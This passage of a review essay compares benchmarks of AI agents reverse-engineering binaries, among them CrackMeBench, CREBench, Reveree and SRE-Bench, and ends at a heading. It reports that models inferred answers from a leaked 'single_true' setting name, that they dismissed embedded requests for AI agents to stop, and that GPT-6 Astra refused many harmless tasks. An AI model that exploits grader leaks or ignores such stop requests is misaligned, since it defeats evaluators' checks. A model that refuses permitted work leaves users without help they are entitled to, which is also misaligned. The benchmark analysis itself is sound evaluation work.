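| C | 33 | 14 KB | 74 seconds | 151 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Rust | 28 | 383 KB | out of time | out of time | out of time |
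| Go | 37 | 1,245 KB | 249 seconds | out of time | out of time |

If the three calculations were about equally hard, most of the added difficulty came from finding a few relevant lines among thousands of irrelevant ones. Static linking creates the same obstacle for human analysts.

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 generated tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. Of the eight public crackmes, GPT-5.5 solved three, Claude Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. All three models did worse on the public programs even though solutions may be online, so any solutions they remembered didn't make up for the programs' greater complexity.

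These scores measure speed as well as skill. Across both sets, 31 of the 60 runs failed, each because the agent ran out of time before submitting anything. No model submitted a wrong answer, so the pass@1 and pass@3 scores are identical (pass@3 here means up to three submissions within a single run). David and Gervais warn that agents may copy one valid serial number instead of working out the general rule, though no submission failed for that reason.

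Some of the difference in speed may come from how quickly each company's servers responded or how long each model reasoned between commands, rather than from skill at reverse engineering. In the five minutes allowed for the Rust task, GPT-5.5 ran 33 commands and Claude Opus 4.7 ran 13. Kimi K2 solved only one public crackme, with five seconds left. David and Gervais chose the tight limit deliberately and say it isn't meant to resemble an expert's working session. With an hour per program, the scores would probably be higher and the ranking might be different.

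### Partial credit for ciphers

Chen and colleagues built a larger set around one kind of program. They wrote small implementations of 48 ciphers, which are methods of encrypting data, and produced nine versions of each by varying how the program stored its secret key and how hard the binary was to read. Each of the resulting 432 programs encrypts whatever the user enters and compares the result with a stored value. The agent receives the binary and Ghidra's decompiled code, and can earn 25 points for each of four things:

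- naming the cipher
- recovering the key, along with a second starting value if the cipher uses one
- writing a Python program that encrypts in the same way, which the grader checks on five hidden inputs
- finding the input that the program accepts

Chen and colleagues gave eight models three attempts at each puzzle and kept each model's best score. GPT-5.4 averaged 64 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 59. GPT-5.4 found the accepted input in 59% of the puzzles but earned full marks in 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks in 29% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9%.

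The partial scores help explain the failures. Many ciphers contain distinctive tables of numbers, and a conventional search tool could identify 20 of the 48 from these alone. In the hardest versions, the program keeps the tables scrambled until it runs, and the tool identified only one. Hiding the tables also made the models much worse at naming the cipher. When unsure, they tended to pick a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, answered AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, 306 more times than it should have. Average scores ranged from 92 for the well-known RC4 to 13 for the obscure SC2000. Experienced analysts also rely on familiar patterns, but the models often stopped considering alternatives once they found a rough match.

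The partial scores also contain errors. Some agents found the right key but submitted its bytes in the wrong order, and they got no credit for the key even when they later found the accepted input.

Chen and colleagues also changed the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, while keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. On 48 of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 47.6 points with their harness and 62.7 with OpenAI's Codex harness. That 15-point gap is three times the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on the full set, but they call it small and say their harness isn't holding the model back. The gap may be even larger, because they describe the comparison as using single attempts but elsewhere report the 47.6 as a best-of-three result.

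They attribute the difference to Codex making it easier to test a partial solution, find the first wrong value and fix it. Codex also preserved GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning between steps, which the other harnesses couldn't do.

### Eight stages instead of one score

A typical CTF test reports only the solve rate, the share of puzzles where the agent found the flag. Benkraouda and colleagues think this isn't enough, for three reasons. If every model fails the hardest puzzles, the solve rate doesn't show which came closest. An agent that understood the program but made a mistake in its final script scores zero, the same as one that never opened the file properly, although the two need different improvements. And the agent may have remembered a correct flag instead of working it out.

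Their alternative, Reveree, scores each run's log against eight stages they took from studies of human analysts. Fixed rules check the four action stages, and a language model judges the four insight stages. The model isn't told whether the run succeeded, and it must quote evidence from the log for each stage it credits.

One of the researchers, who had eight years' experience in reverse engineering, scored 15 runs independently and agreed with 53 of the judge's 60 verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the researcher thought the agent understood something that the judge had not credited. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, on whether the agent had worked out what a valid input must look like.

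They tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 puzzles, using a harness called D-CIPHER. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage on the NYU puzzles.

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of file | 100% | 99% |
| Disassemble or decompile it | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
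| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the correct flag | 100% | 0% |

Agents that failed had usually opened the program and looked at its structure, but they were less successful at recognising what the code computed and working out the conditions the input had to meet. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is understanding the code, rather than operating the tools or writing the final script.

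The table supports this, with two reservations. Solved and unsolved runs mostly involved different puzzles, so part of the gap may be because the unsolved puzzles had less recognisable algorithms. Credit for each stage also depends on what an agent wrote down, which may be less than it understood. Only 49% of the successful runs got credit for stating the conditions on the input, although an agent would normally need to know them to find the flag. In the other successful runs, some agents may have found a shortcut, and some may have used the conditions in a script without explaining them.

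The picoCTF results show the opposite pattern. Unsolved runs reached more of the analysis stages than solved ones, and only 6% of solved runs included any disassembly or decompilation. Benkraouda and colleagues note that these puzzles are mostly easy and come with source code. High picoCTF scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can read compiled programs. Opus 4.7 scored 93% on picoCTF and 48% on the NYU puzzles.

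The models also ranked differently by solve rate than by progress through the stages. GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised for programming, had the lowest solve rate of the nine, at 45%, but reached the largest share of stages, at 62%. Solve rates don't show why runs failed. GPT-5.3 Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its spending limit in 95% of its own.

Benkraouda and colleagues also report that larger and newer models weren't reliably better. The evidence for this is weak, because each model had one attempt per puzzle and there were fewer than 90 puzzles, so chance can easily move a solve rate by five percentage points in either direction. The smallest GPT-5 model beat the full-sized one by less than two points, or roughly one puzzle.

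### Getting stuck

In all three studies, unsuccessful agents kept investigating without getting closer to an answer. David and Gervais describe agents that found the password-checking code but kept exploring until time ran out. In Benkraouda and colleagues' study, failed runs repeated commands and reanalysed the whole program more often, while successful ones moved from reading code to writing a solver. On the NYU puzzles, the median solved run took 1.9 minutes, compared with 12.2 minutes for the median unsolved run.

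Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their agents' use of the debugger GDB. Attempts that never used it earned full marks 13.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for attempts that used it eight times or more. They don't think the debugger did any harm, because agents mostly turned to it repeatedly after they had already lost track of the overall solution. Successful agents used it briefly to confirm a specific guess. Human experts who reviewed six of the logs noticed that the agents were slow to change approach when blocked. For instance, agents kept trying to identify a cipher when they already had enough information to find the answer without knowing its name.

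Larger limits helped only a little, which suggests that the problem isn't only a lack of time or money. Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle, and Opus 4.7 then solved four of the 28 puzzles it had failed (14%). When told to persist, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 15% of the puzzles it had failed. The models might have solved some of these puzzles on a second attempt with the original settings. Chen and colleagues doubled the limits on steps and text for three models on ten puzzles, and the average scores rose by less than two points.

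Benkraouda and colleagues infer that the agents had reached the limits of their competence. That is plausible for these models in this harness, but the harness itself may have limited them. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their hardest puzzles, it found the accepted input in 33% of them with the D-CIPHER harness and 52% with Codex. Some failures that look like poor comprehension might therefore disappear if the same model had better ways to test its ideas. An extra $2 is also too small an increase to show much about what a model could do with $50.

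Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On a set of NYU puzzles, Opus 4.7's solve rate fell from 52% at the lowest effort setting to 45% at the highest, while GPT-5.3 Codex's rose from 24% to 35%. Opus 4.7's decline is some evidence against the prediction that patience helps in reverse engineering, but these were again single attempts under a fixed budget, and a model that uses more of the budget on each step can take fewer steps.

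### Easy to rerun, but small

The main advantage of these benchmarks is that other researchers can check the results. David and Gervais released their programs, graders and logs, and Chen and colleagues published their puzzles and testing software. Repeating all 60 CrackMeBench runs would cost about $40 at the prices David and Gervais used. For SRE-Bench, by contrast, outsiders have to ask Spence and colleagues to run the test.

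Publishing the puzzles also lets later models train on them. David and Gervais can generate new versions with different passwords and constants, but a model that has seen the templates would still know what kind of program to expect. Chen and colleagues say they reimplemented all 48 ciphers in CREBench by hand to reduce contamination, but Spence and colleagues describe 39 of the 48 programs as slight modifications of open-source projects. In either case, the ciphers themselves are public, and identifying them is part of the test.

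The programs are also very small, averaging 36 lines in the generated part of CrackMeBench and 526 in CREBench. AgentRE-Bench, another purpose-built set from 2026, has 70 tasks based on 13 programs that imitate features of malware, and those programs average 64 lines. An agent can read the whole program, so these tests hardly measure an analyst's skill at deciding what to skip. The Rust and Go crackmes are a partial exception because of their library code, and they were among the hardest tasks in their set.

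Protection is similarly limited. Spence and colleagues found that the protection code in AgentRE-Bench totals 376 lines of C. Chen and colleagues hid the ciphers' tables but didn't use professional obfuscation tools, partly because the decompiled code would often have been too long for a model to take in at once. Vendors and malware authors have no reason to keep decompiled code short enough for a model.

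Small puzzles may also be too easy for newer models. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in any of these studies, solved all but one of the generated crackmes within five minutes each, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Spence and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-5.5 and a stronger model both earned full marks on a program of about 1,100 lines.

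## How SRE-Bench was built

The programs in SRE-Bench are too long to read in full. The 19 programs average 16,916 lines of source code, about 32 times the average in CREBench. At the pace of the experts in Mantovani and colleagues' experiment, reading one from start to finish would take about 73 hours. Spence and colleagues keep the programs private so that models can't train on them. Vals AI, which helped develop the benchmark and still hosts it, presented it under an earlier name in *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a results page from August.

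### Five designs in four languages

The programs cover five domains. Reverse engineering specialists wrote each program from a private specification, in C, C++, Rust and Go. The firmware has no Go version, because Go's built-in support code doesn't suit a device without an operating system.

| Domain | Average lines | What the agent gets besides the binary | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
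| Network protocol | 20,166 | five partial recordings of network traffic | write a client that can talk to a live server |
| Game | 20,424 | the player's manual | submit moves that trigger six hidden events |
| File format | 15,765 | six compressed archives and their passwords | write a decoder that restores the original files |
| Simulated malware | 16,801 | nothing | write a tool that cleans up an infected system |
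| Firmware | 9,592 | a console connected to an emulated device | take control of the device |

The 19 programs amount to only about five distinct pieces of software. No two share source code, but Spence and colleagues describe only one design per domain. They call the network, game and firmware programs ports, meaning versions of the same software in different languages, and all four versions of the game behave identically. Keeping the same design makes languages easier to compare, because the task doesn't change.

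The specialists had an average of six years' experience and spent more than 5,000 hours on the project. They produced about 348,000 lines of code, including the software that protects the binaries, or close to 70 lines an hour, not counting the graders. Few programmers could keep up that pace by hand, so AI coding tools may have written some of the code. If so, its style may be more familiar to language models than one would expect of privately written code.

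For each program, the specialists also wrote a reference solution that earns full marks, which proves that a solution exists. But the specialists presumably knew the design, so this doesn't show that an analyst could find a solution from the binary alone.

### How the graders decide

Each binary comes with six tasks worth one point each. Fixed programs score every task, with no language model as judge, and agents don't see their scores while they work.

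In the network domain, the agent's client connects to a server that awards points for how far the client gets through the protocol. The client can send at most 64 messages, so it can't succeed by trying messages at random. The server also chooses a new key for each session, so replaying a recording of an earlier success doesn't work. To earn the last point, the client must complete every stage in a single session without errors.

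The game is a text-based dungeon crawler with 20 floors. It has six hidden events that never happen in ordinary play, and it shows no message when one is triggered. The agent submits a list of moves, and the grader replays them to see which events they trigger. Some ordinary parts of the game contain the same kinds of code as the hidden events, so unusual-looking code isn't a reliable sign of a hidden event.

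The malware program imitates six kinds of malicious behaviour, including ransomware and cryptocurrency mining, but can't affect anything outside its test environment. The grader records the state of a clean system, infects it, runs the agent's clean-up tool and compares the result with the record. The tool earns a point for a behaviour only if it removes the traces, prevents the behaviour from returning and leaves harmless data alone. If it changes anything that was there before the infection, it loses every point.

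Part of the difficulty in this domain came from the instructions. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how the grader judged a clean-up, Claude Opus 5.5's full-solution rate on the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

The firmware runs on an invented microcontroller, which the agent operates through an emulator that allows up to 5,000 commands per session. The emulator awards points for six milestones, from first contact to full control. The agent knows that the score runs from zero to six but has to discover what the milestones are.

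None of SRE-Bench's graders requires an explanation, so the benchmark covers only the kind of reverse engineering that is easiest to check. For example, a working clean-up tool is only indirect evidence that the agent could explain what the malware did.

### Writing a decoder from an encoder

To write a decoder in the file-format domain, the agent has to work out each step of the compression and then reverse it.

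For example, a compressor might encode the sensor readings 1200, 1210, 1210 and 1210 in two steps. It first replaces each reading after the first with the change from the previous one, which gives 1200, 10, 0, 0. It then replaces the repeated zeros with a count. A decoder has to expand the count back into zeros and then add up the changes. If it misreads the 10 as 11, the last three readings are all wrong.

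The compressor in SRE-Bench has many more steps. It rearranges the data to make it easier to compress, then tries several methods on each block and keeps the smallest result. A decoder has to handle all of these methods, because blocks in the same archive may use different ones. The compressor can also encrypt the archive and add spare data for repairing damage. Spence and colleagues based the compression on six common algorithms but modified each one, so knowing the standard versions helps only partly.

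Each of the six archives needs more of the decoder than the one before, so a decoder that handles the last can handle them all. The first tests the outer wrapper and its repair data, and the second adds the main compression methods. The third contains whole folders, including file permissions and empty directories. The fourth uses an extra stage that the compressor applies only at high settings, and the fifth contains damage that the decoder must repair. The last has its blocks in a scrambled order and as much damage as the repair data can correct.

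One wrong byte or file permission in the restored files loses the point for that archive. Automatic checks also make sure the binary contains no decoder and doesn't use a standard compression library.

The agent can still test much of its work. Because it has the encoder, it can compress its own files and see whether its decoder restores them, or damage an archive and try to repair it. It can't do this kind of check in the game, where hidden events happen without any signal. Agents can therefore check their work much more easily in some domains than in others, even though all the graders are equally strict.

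### From 19 programs to 262 binaries

Spence and colleagues compiled each program several times with different settings.

| Programs | Builds of each | Binaries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 network, game, file-format and malware programs | 8 without added protection | 128 |
| The same 16 programs | 8 with added protection | 128 |
| 3 firmware programs | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | 262 |

The eight unprotected builds cover every combination of optimisation, symbols and linking. Vals AI labels each build with its settings, so `revgame__go-opt-nosym-static` is the Go version of the game, optimised, stripped and statically linked. All eight protected builds start from these same settings, so comparing each one with the matching unprotected build shows the effect of protection alone. The firmware builds differ only in optimisation. The benchmark has six tasks for each binary, or 1,572 in total.

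The 262 tests are not independent. An agent starts afresh on each build, but a program that is hard to understand in one build will probably be hard in the others. Spence and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol's average score a margin of 0.14 points out of six, which is about right for 254 unrelated results. If scores depended only on the program and not on the build, there would effectively be 19 results, and the margin would be about 0.5. Comparisons between builds of the same program are more reliable, because the program's difficulty largely cancels out.

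### Protection

The specialists wrote 44 protection mechanisms in 27,000 lines of code. They include the usual obfuscation, encryption and debugger checks, as well as mechanisms that detect tampering or stop the program from working outside its intended setting. The eight protected builds use different combinations of these. Four work offline, and the other four need a licence server. The mechanisms work only on Linux programs, so the firmware has its own protections.

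Spence and colleagues want their protections to make analysis slower and more expensive. They don't claim that the protections are unbreakable. They assume that the analyst controls the computer and can eventually observe any code it runs.

More than half of the mechanisms have no public implementation, so models can't have learned about them from published code. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how well agents would do on ordinary malware, which often reuses well-known protection tools that a model might recognise. It could also overestimate how well they would do on the best commercial protection, because the suite is at an early stage of development and some companies have been improving their products for years.

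Spence and colleagues also tried adding requests for AI agents to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed these in a single reasoning step, and in one configuration the requests helped agents find the protected code. They are not included in any of the eight protected builds.

### Looking for shortcuts

Spence and colleagues tested unfinished programs for shortcuts by running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra on them with the real graders. When an agent found a hidden behaviour through its readable name, they removed the name and added a check that rejects any new build with a similar leak.

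Such leaks are easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in an unrelated biology test, where models were given sets of five proteins and had to pick those that would bind to a target. The instructions didn't state that each set had only one right answer, but some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this leak.

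Several graders also generate new secrets for each run, so an agent can't score by reusing answers from an earlier run. But an audit can reveal only the shortcuts that the auditing agents find. A stronger model might find others, and its score alone wouldn't show that it had.

The timing of the audits is unclear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks after Vals AI published results for other models. Either Spence and colleagues had early access to Astra, or they continued the audits after those results came out. If they continued, any fixes they made could affect comparisons between earlier and later scores.

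### Testing the effects of size and secrecy

Writing large programs from scratch takes a lot of work, so Spence and colleagues tested whether it was necessary. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same type of decoding task for three compressors, each in the eight unprotected builds. The first was a private program of about 1,100 lines. The second was gzip, a widely used public compressor, with about 200 lines of its central code changed. The third was a large private compressor from SRE-Bench.

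| Compressor | Model | Fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| Small private | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 minutes |
| Large private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 minutes |
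| Large private | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 minutes |

The small private program was easy for both models, so keeping a program secret isn't enough to make it hard. The large one took at least 13 times as long and cost at least 15 times as much.

The evidence on contamination is weaker. Spence and colleagues conclude that the models did well on gzip because they recognised it. But gzip may have been easier mostly because it is simpler. It relies on one main compression method, while the large private program uses several and adds a repair scheme. A better test would compare gzip with a private compressor of similar complexity. Spence and colleagues also say gzip was as cheap to solve as the small program, although it cost 1.7 to 2.4 times as much.

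The gap between the two models on the large program is also uncertain. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 didn't fully solve any file-format binary in the main evaluation, which included these same eight builds, so its three successes must come from separate runs. Either those runs used a different set-up or chance has a large effect on the results.

### Few programs, and none of the largest

The longest program in SRE-Bench has 29,346 lines, but Spence and colleagues note that real software can have hundreds of thousands. An analyst facing a program of that size has to ignore nearly all of it, and SRE-Bench can't show how well agents would cope.

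SRE-Bench has other gaps. Apart from the firmware, every program runs on Linux, whereas most of the files in van Liebergen and colleagues' malware data were Windows programs. The firmware results come from only six binaries. The programs are also deliberately tricky, with hidden events and decoys that ordinary software wouldn't have, although malware authors do plant decoys.

Spence and colleagues acknowledge that 19 programs is a small number and that more would make the results for each domain more precise. They reply that every program, grader and protection had to be new, since using public programs would defeat the purpose, and that the benchmark already separates the five models in their public comparison by a factor of 17. This defence is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has fully solved all but two of the binaries within four attempts, which leaves little room to measure improvement in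 the best models, at least when they get several tries.

### A test that outsiders can't inspect

Because the programs are private, other researchers can't look for mistakes in the graders or shortcuts that the audits missed. They can still ask Spence and colleagues to test a model, and Vals AI publishes the score, cost and number of steps for individual runs. Testing is also expensive. The public comparison of five models cost $31,400 and took 1,812 hours of computing time.

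Researchers who use existing puzzles have the opposite problem. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares people and agents on two small puzzles. The models may have seen the puzzles' source code, and the paper treats this contamination as an unresolved threat to its results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives similar concerns about older security tests as a reason for using SRE-Bench.

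Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks modelled on ProgramBench, argues for using public programs because a model that has seen a program's source code in training may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. That is plausible, but it only partly answers Spence and colleagues, who worry that a model could skip much of the work by recognising what a program is for. Such recognition matters less in ProgramBench, where agents get the documentation, than in SRE-Bench, where finding out what the program does is part of the task.

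Privacy also has limits, because an agent analysing a binary has to send pieces of it to the model, which usually runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI reports running its evaluations in its own research environment or through its public interface. There is no sign that any company has trained on the material, but keeping it out of future training data depends on the companies themselves, which want high scores.

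Three of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have staff among the paper's authors. Vals AI's August citation lists eight authors, most from universities and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. A later version of the paper adds four more, all from the three companies. The August pages already gave the same numbers of programs, binaries and tasks, so the added authors probably had little influence on the basic design. The risk of bias is greater for the evaluations run inside the companies, which outsiders can't repeat.

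It isn't obvious whether any bias would favor a higher or a lower score, because OpenAI used Astra's score both to promote the model and as evidence in a risk assessment that led it to impose stricter safeguards.

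## What models achieved on SRE-Bench

SRE-Bench results depend heavily on which of two sets of conditions a model runs under. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of its graded binaries under one set and 55.8% under the other. A binary counts as fully solved when the model earns all six points on it.

### Two settings

In the public setting, Spence and colleagues tested eight models in roughly the form customers get, with the companies' cybersecurity safeguards switched on. Every model ran at its highest reasoning effort in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. Each model had one attempt at each of the 262 binaries, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per attempt.

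OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the internal results, which cover three OpenAI models and two Anthropic ones. The models ran in their developers' harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, with no safeguards or budget limit. Each model had four attempts at every binary at the highest effort setting. Customers can't use the models in this form.

### Refusals

The table gives the public results. Costs and times are averages per graded binary.

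| Model | Graded | Fully solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 |
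| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 | 66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% | $26.60 | 149 |

A run went ungraded if the model refused on safety grounds or hit its text limit. Most of the runs that hit the limit were Grok 4.5's. GPT-6 Astra had 81 ungraded binaries, mostly because of refusals. Its score is 82.3% if those binaries are excluded and 56.9% if they count as failures.

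The 56.9% score, which counts refusals as failures, is the better guide for someone who needs a binary analysed, because a refusal is as useless to them as a wrong answer. A researcher measuring the model's skill would rather exclude refusals, but that works only if the refused binaries were about as hard as the others, and they weren't. GPT-6 Astra has no graded result for any of the 64 game binaries or the six firmware binaries, while it completed 181 of the 192 binaries in the other three domains.

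The public success rate of 82.3% excludes the game, which was by far the model's weakest domain in the internal setting. In the three domains it completed in public, its internal success rate was 94%. On those domains, the gap between the two settings is therefore about 12 points, twice the difference between the headline figures of 82.3% and 88.0%.

Spence and colleagues note that the tasks don't involve attacking anything, and they worry that so many refusals limit the model's practical value for reverse engineering. A dungeon game set off more refusals than simulated malware, and they don't explain why. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. In its launch announcement, the company said it planned to give defenders a less restricted version for work including malware analysis, so those users may meet fewer refusals.

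Vals AI counts ungraded runs as zero on its results page, so averages there can be lower than the paper's for the same runs. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on five firmware binaries and had no graded result for the sixth. Its firmware average is 6.00 in the paper and 5.00 on the results page.

### Without safeguards or limits

In the internal setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of binaries in a single attempt (pass@1) and 99.2% within four (pass@4). Both figures are calculated from its success rate on each binary.

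| Successes in four attempts | Binaries | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 764 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 262 | 922 |

It succeeded in 922 of 1,048 attempts (88.0%) and solved 260 of the 262 binaries at least once (99.2%).

Most of its 126 failed attempts came close to passing. It completed 97.0% of the individual tasks across all attempts, so it earned about 4.5 of the six points on average when it failed.

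With an extra sentence in the prompt about how the malware grader works, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% in one attempt and 98.1% within four. Without it, Opus 5.5 reached 76.3% in one attempt. The sentence made almost no difference to Claude Mythos 5.1, which went from 53.3% to 53.9%. Spence and colleagues describe testing this change only on Anthropic's models and don't say which wording OpenAI's models were given. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 could therefore be about six points if Astra had the extra sentence, or about 12 if it didn't.

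### Strong on some programs, weak on others

Success rates varied widely between domains, which an overall percentage doesn't show. The next table gives the share of attempts that fully succeeded in each domain in the internal setting, averaged over the programming languages.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
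| Network protocol | 94.1% | 98.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Firmware | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 20.3% | 8.2% | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Game | 12.5% | 5.1% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

Mythos 5.1 scored 53.9% overall. It almost always solved the file-format, network and firmware binaries, which make up 51% of the benchmark, and almost never solved the rest, so the overall score isn't its chance of solving any given binary. The benchmark has only about five distinct designs, and the score depends heavily on which ones Spence and colleagues chose. If they had written two games and no compressor, Mythos 5.1 would probably have scored much lower.

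The newer models improved on the older ones almost entirely in the malware and game tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score on file formats and network protocols, which left GPT-6 Astra little room to improve.

A model can understand part of the game and still have a low solve rate. In the public setting, GPT-5.6 Sol never found all six hidden events in any binary, but it found 3.57 on average. The two binaries that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and the five that Opus 5.5 never solved, were all versions of the game.

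These results partly fit the prediction that AI does best where answers are easy to check. GPT-6 Astra failed in only one of 256 attempts at the decoder, which an agent can test for itself, and in 81 of 256 at the game, where it gets no feedback. But the game may just be harder to understand, and GPT-6 Astra did well on malware even though an agent that has written a clean-up tool can't easily confirm that it has found everything.

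### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Models solved far more binaries when they reasoned for longer. The table compares two OpenAI models in the internal setting. Output is the average length of a model's text per attempt, in thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

| Effort | Sol, one attempt | Sol, within four | Sol, output | Astra, one attempt | Astra, within four | Astra, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
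| Low | not run | not run | not run | 52.3% | 67.2% | 21 |
| Medium | 5.8% | 8.8% | 29 | 72.2% | 90.1% | 34 |
| High | 16.7% | 23.3% | 71 | 74.7% | 92.4% | 39 |
| Extra high | 41.2% | 53.8% | 143 | 77.7% | 94.3% | 43 |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 68.7% | 242 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 70 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about eight times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort, and solved nearly ten times as many binaries. Opus 5.5's score rose from 53.1% at low effort to 82.1% at maximum effort.

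GPT-5.6 Sol also used tokens much more efficiently when it reasoned longer than when it made more attempts. Four attempts at high effort used about 284,000 tokens in total and solved 23.3% of binaries, while a single attempt at extra-high effort used half as many tokens and solved 41.2%. A single attempt also gives only one answer, so nobody has to choose between several.

These results are better evidence on whether longer reasoning helps than Benkraouda and colleagues' small puzzles, where Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse at its highest effort setting. They come from far more attempts on much longer programs, with no spending limit to penalise long reasoning.

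Writing more text doesn't explain all of the improvement between models. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra solved almost as many binaries as GPT-5.6 Sol did at maximum effort, with less than a tenth of the text. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the third OpenAI model, wrote 42% more than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, but its single-attempt solve rate was only one point higher.

### Finding the right answer among four

The 99.2% figure assumes that someone can tell which of the four attempts is correct, as SRE-Bench's private grader can. An analyst without a grader who picked one of GPT-6 Astra's four submissions at random would have an 88.0% chance of picking a correct one, the same as with a single attempt.

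For 69 binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect submissions. On the Rust version of the game, for example, it solved 15 of the 16 builds (94%) within four attempts, but only 23 of the 64 attempts succeeded, so a submission picked at random would have been wrong nearly two times in three.

Checking submissions against the binary would help, but it is easiest for decoders, which accounted for only one of GPT-6 Astra's 126 failed attempts. An analyst could test four decoders on sample files and discard any that failed. But the game accounted for 81 failures and malware for 30, and in those domains the analyst would have trouble seeing that something was missing.

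Most of the benefit of extra attempts comes from the second, if the analyst can recognise success. By the usual pass@k formula, the counts above give 95.3% for two attempts and 98.0% for three. Spence and colleagues suggest a better test, in which an agent must choose one of its four submissions before the grader sees any of them. The current results don't measure how well any model could make that choice.

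### Optimisation, linking and symbols

In the public setting, compiler optimisation and static linking, which have traditionally made reverse engineering harder for people, had little effect on the four strongest models. The weaker models lost 17% to 41% of their points on optimised programs.

Stripping symbols made more difference, lowering the scores of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost between 10% and 15%, while GPT-6 Astra scored about the same with or without symbols. Spence and colleagues think weaker models rely on names to navigate a program. That is plausible, but percentages exaggerate the losses of the very weakest models. GLM-5.2 averaged only 0.21 points out of six, so a small change in points is a large share of its score.

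The results support the prediction that obstacles which mainly add repetitive work hinder models less than people. However, Spence and colleagues report no human scores on these binaries, so the comparison with people is based on general experience.

These obstacles can make runs more expensive even when they lower scores only slightly. The individual runs that Vals AI published for GPT-5.6 Sol include the easiest and hardest unprotected builds of 16 programs. On the easiest builds, which were unoptimised, dynamically linked and still had their symbols, the model averaged 5.4 points at a cost of $24. On the hardest, which were optimised, statically linked and stripped of symbols, it averaged 4.7 points at $38.

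Individual runs don't reliably show the effect of any one setting, because chance plays a large part in the scores. In one pair of C++ malware binaries that differed only in their symbols, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the version with symbols and four points on the stripped version. The malware grader is so strict that a small mistake can affect the score more than any difference in the binary's readability.

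### Programming languages

In the public setting, most models did best on programs written in C. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.24 points on C and between 3.39 and 3.64 on the other three languages. Spence and colleagues suggest that this is partly because decompilers produce C-like code, while Go and Rust add a lot of support code and have their own idioms.

The game's four versions behave identically, so it allows the cleanest comparison of languages. In the internal setting, GPT-6 Astra solved the C version in 91% of attempts, the C++ version in 84%, the Go version in 63% and the Rust version in 36%. All five internal models did best on C and worst on Rust.

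GPT-6 Astra didn't always do worse on Go and Rust programs. It solved the Rust and Go malware in 94% of attempts and the C and C++ malware in 83%. In the public setting it also scored highest on Go and lowest on C, but those results include no graded games, the programs on which Go and Rust lowered its scores most. The support code can't fully explain the lower scores, because the malware contains it too.

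### Protected programs

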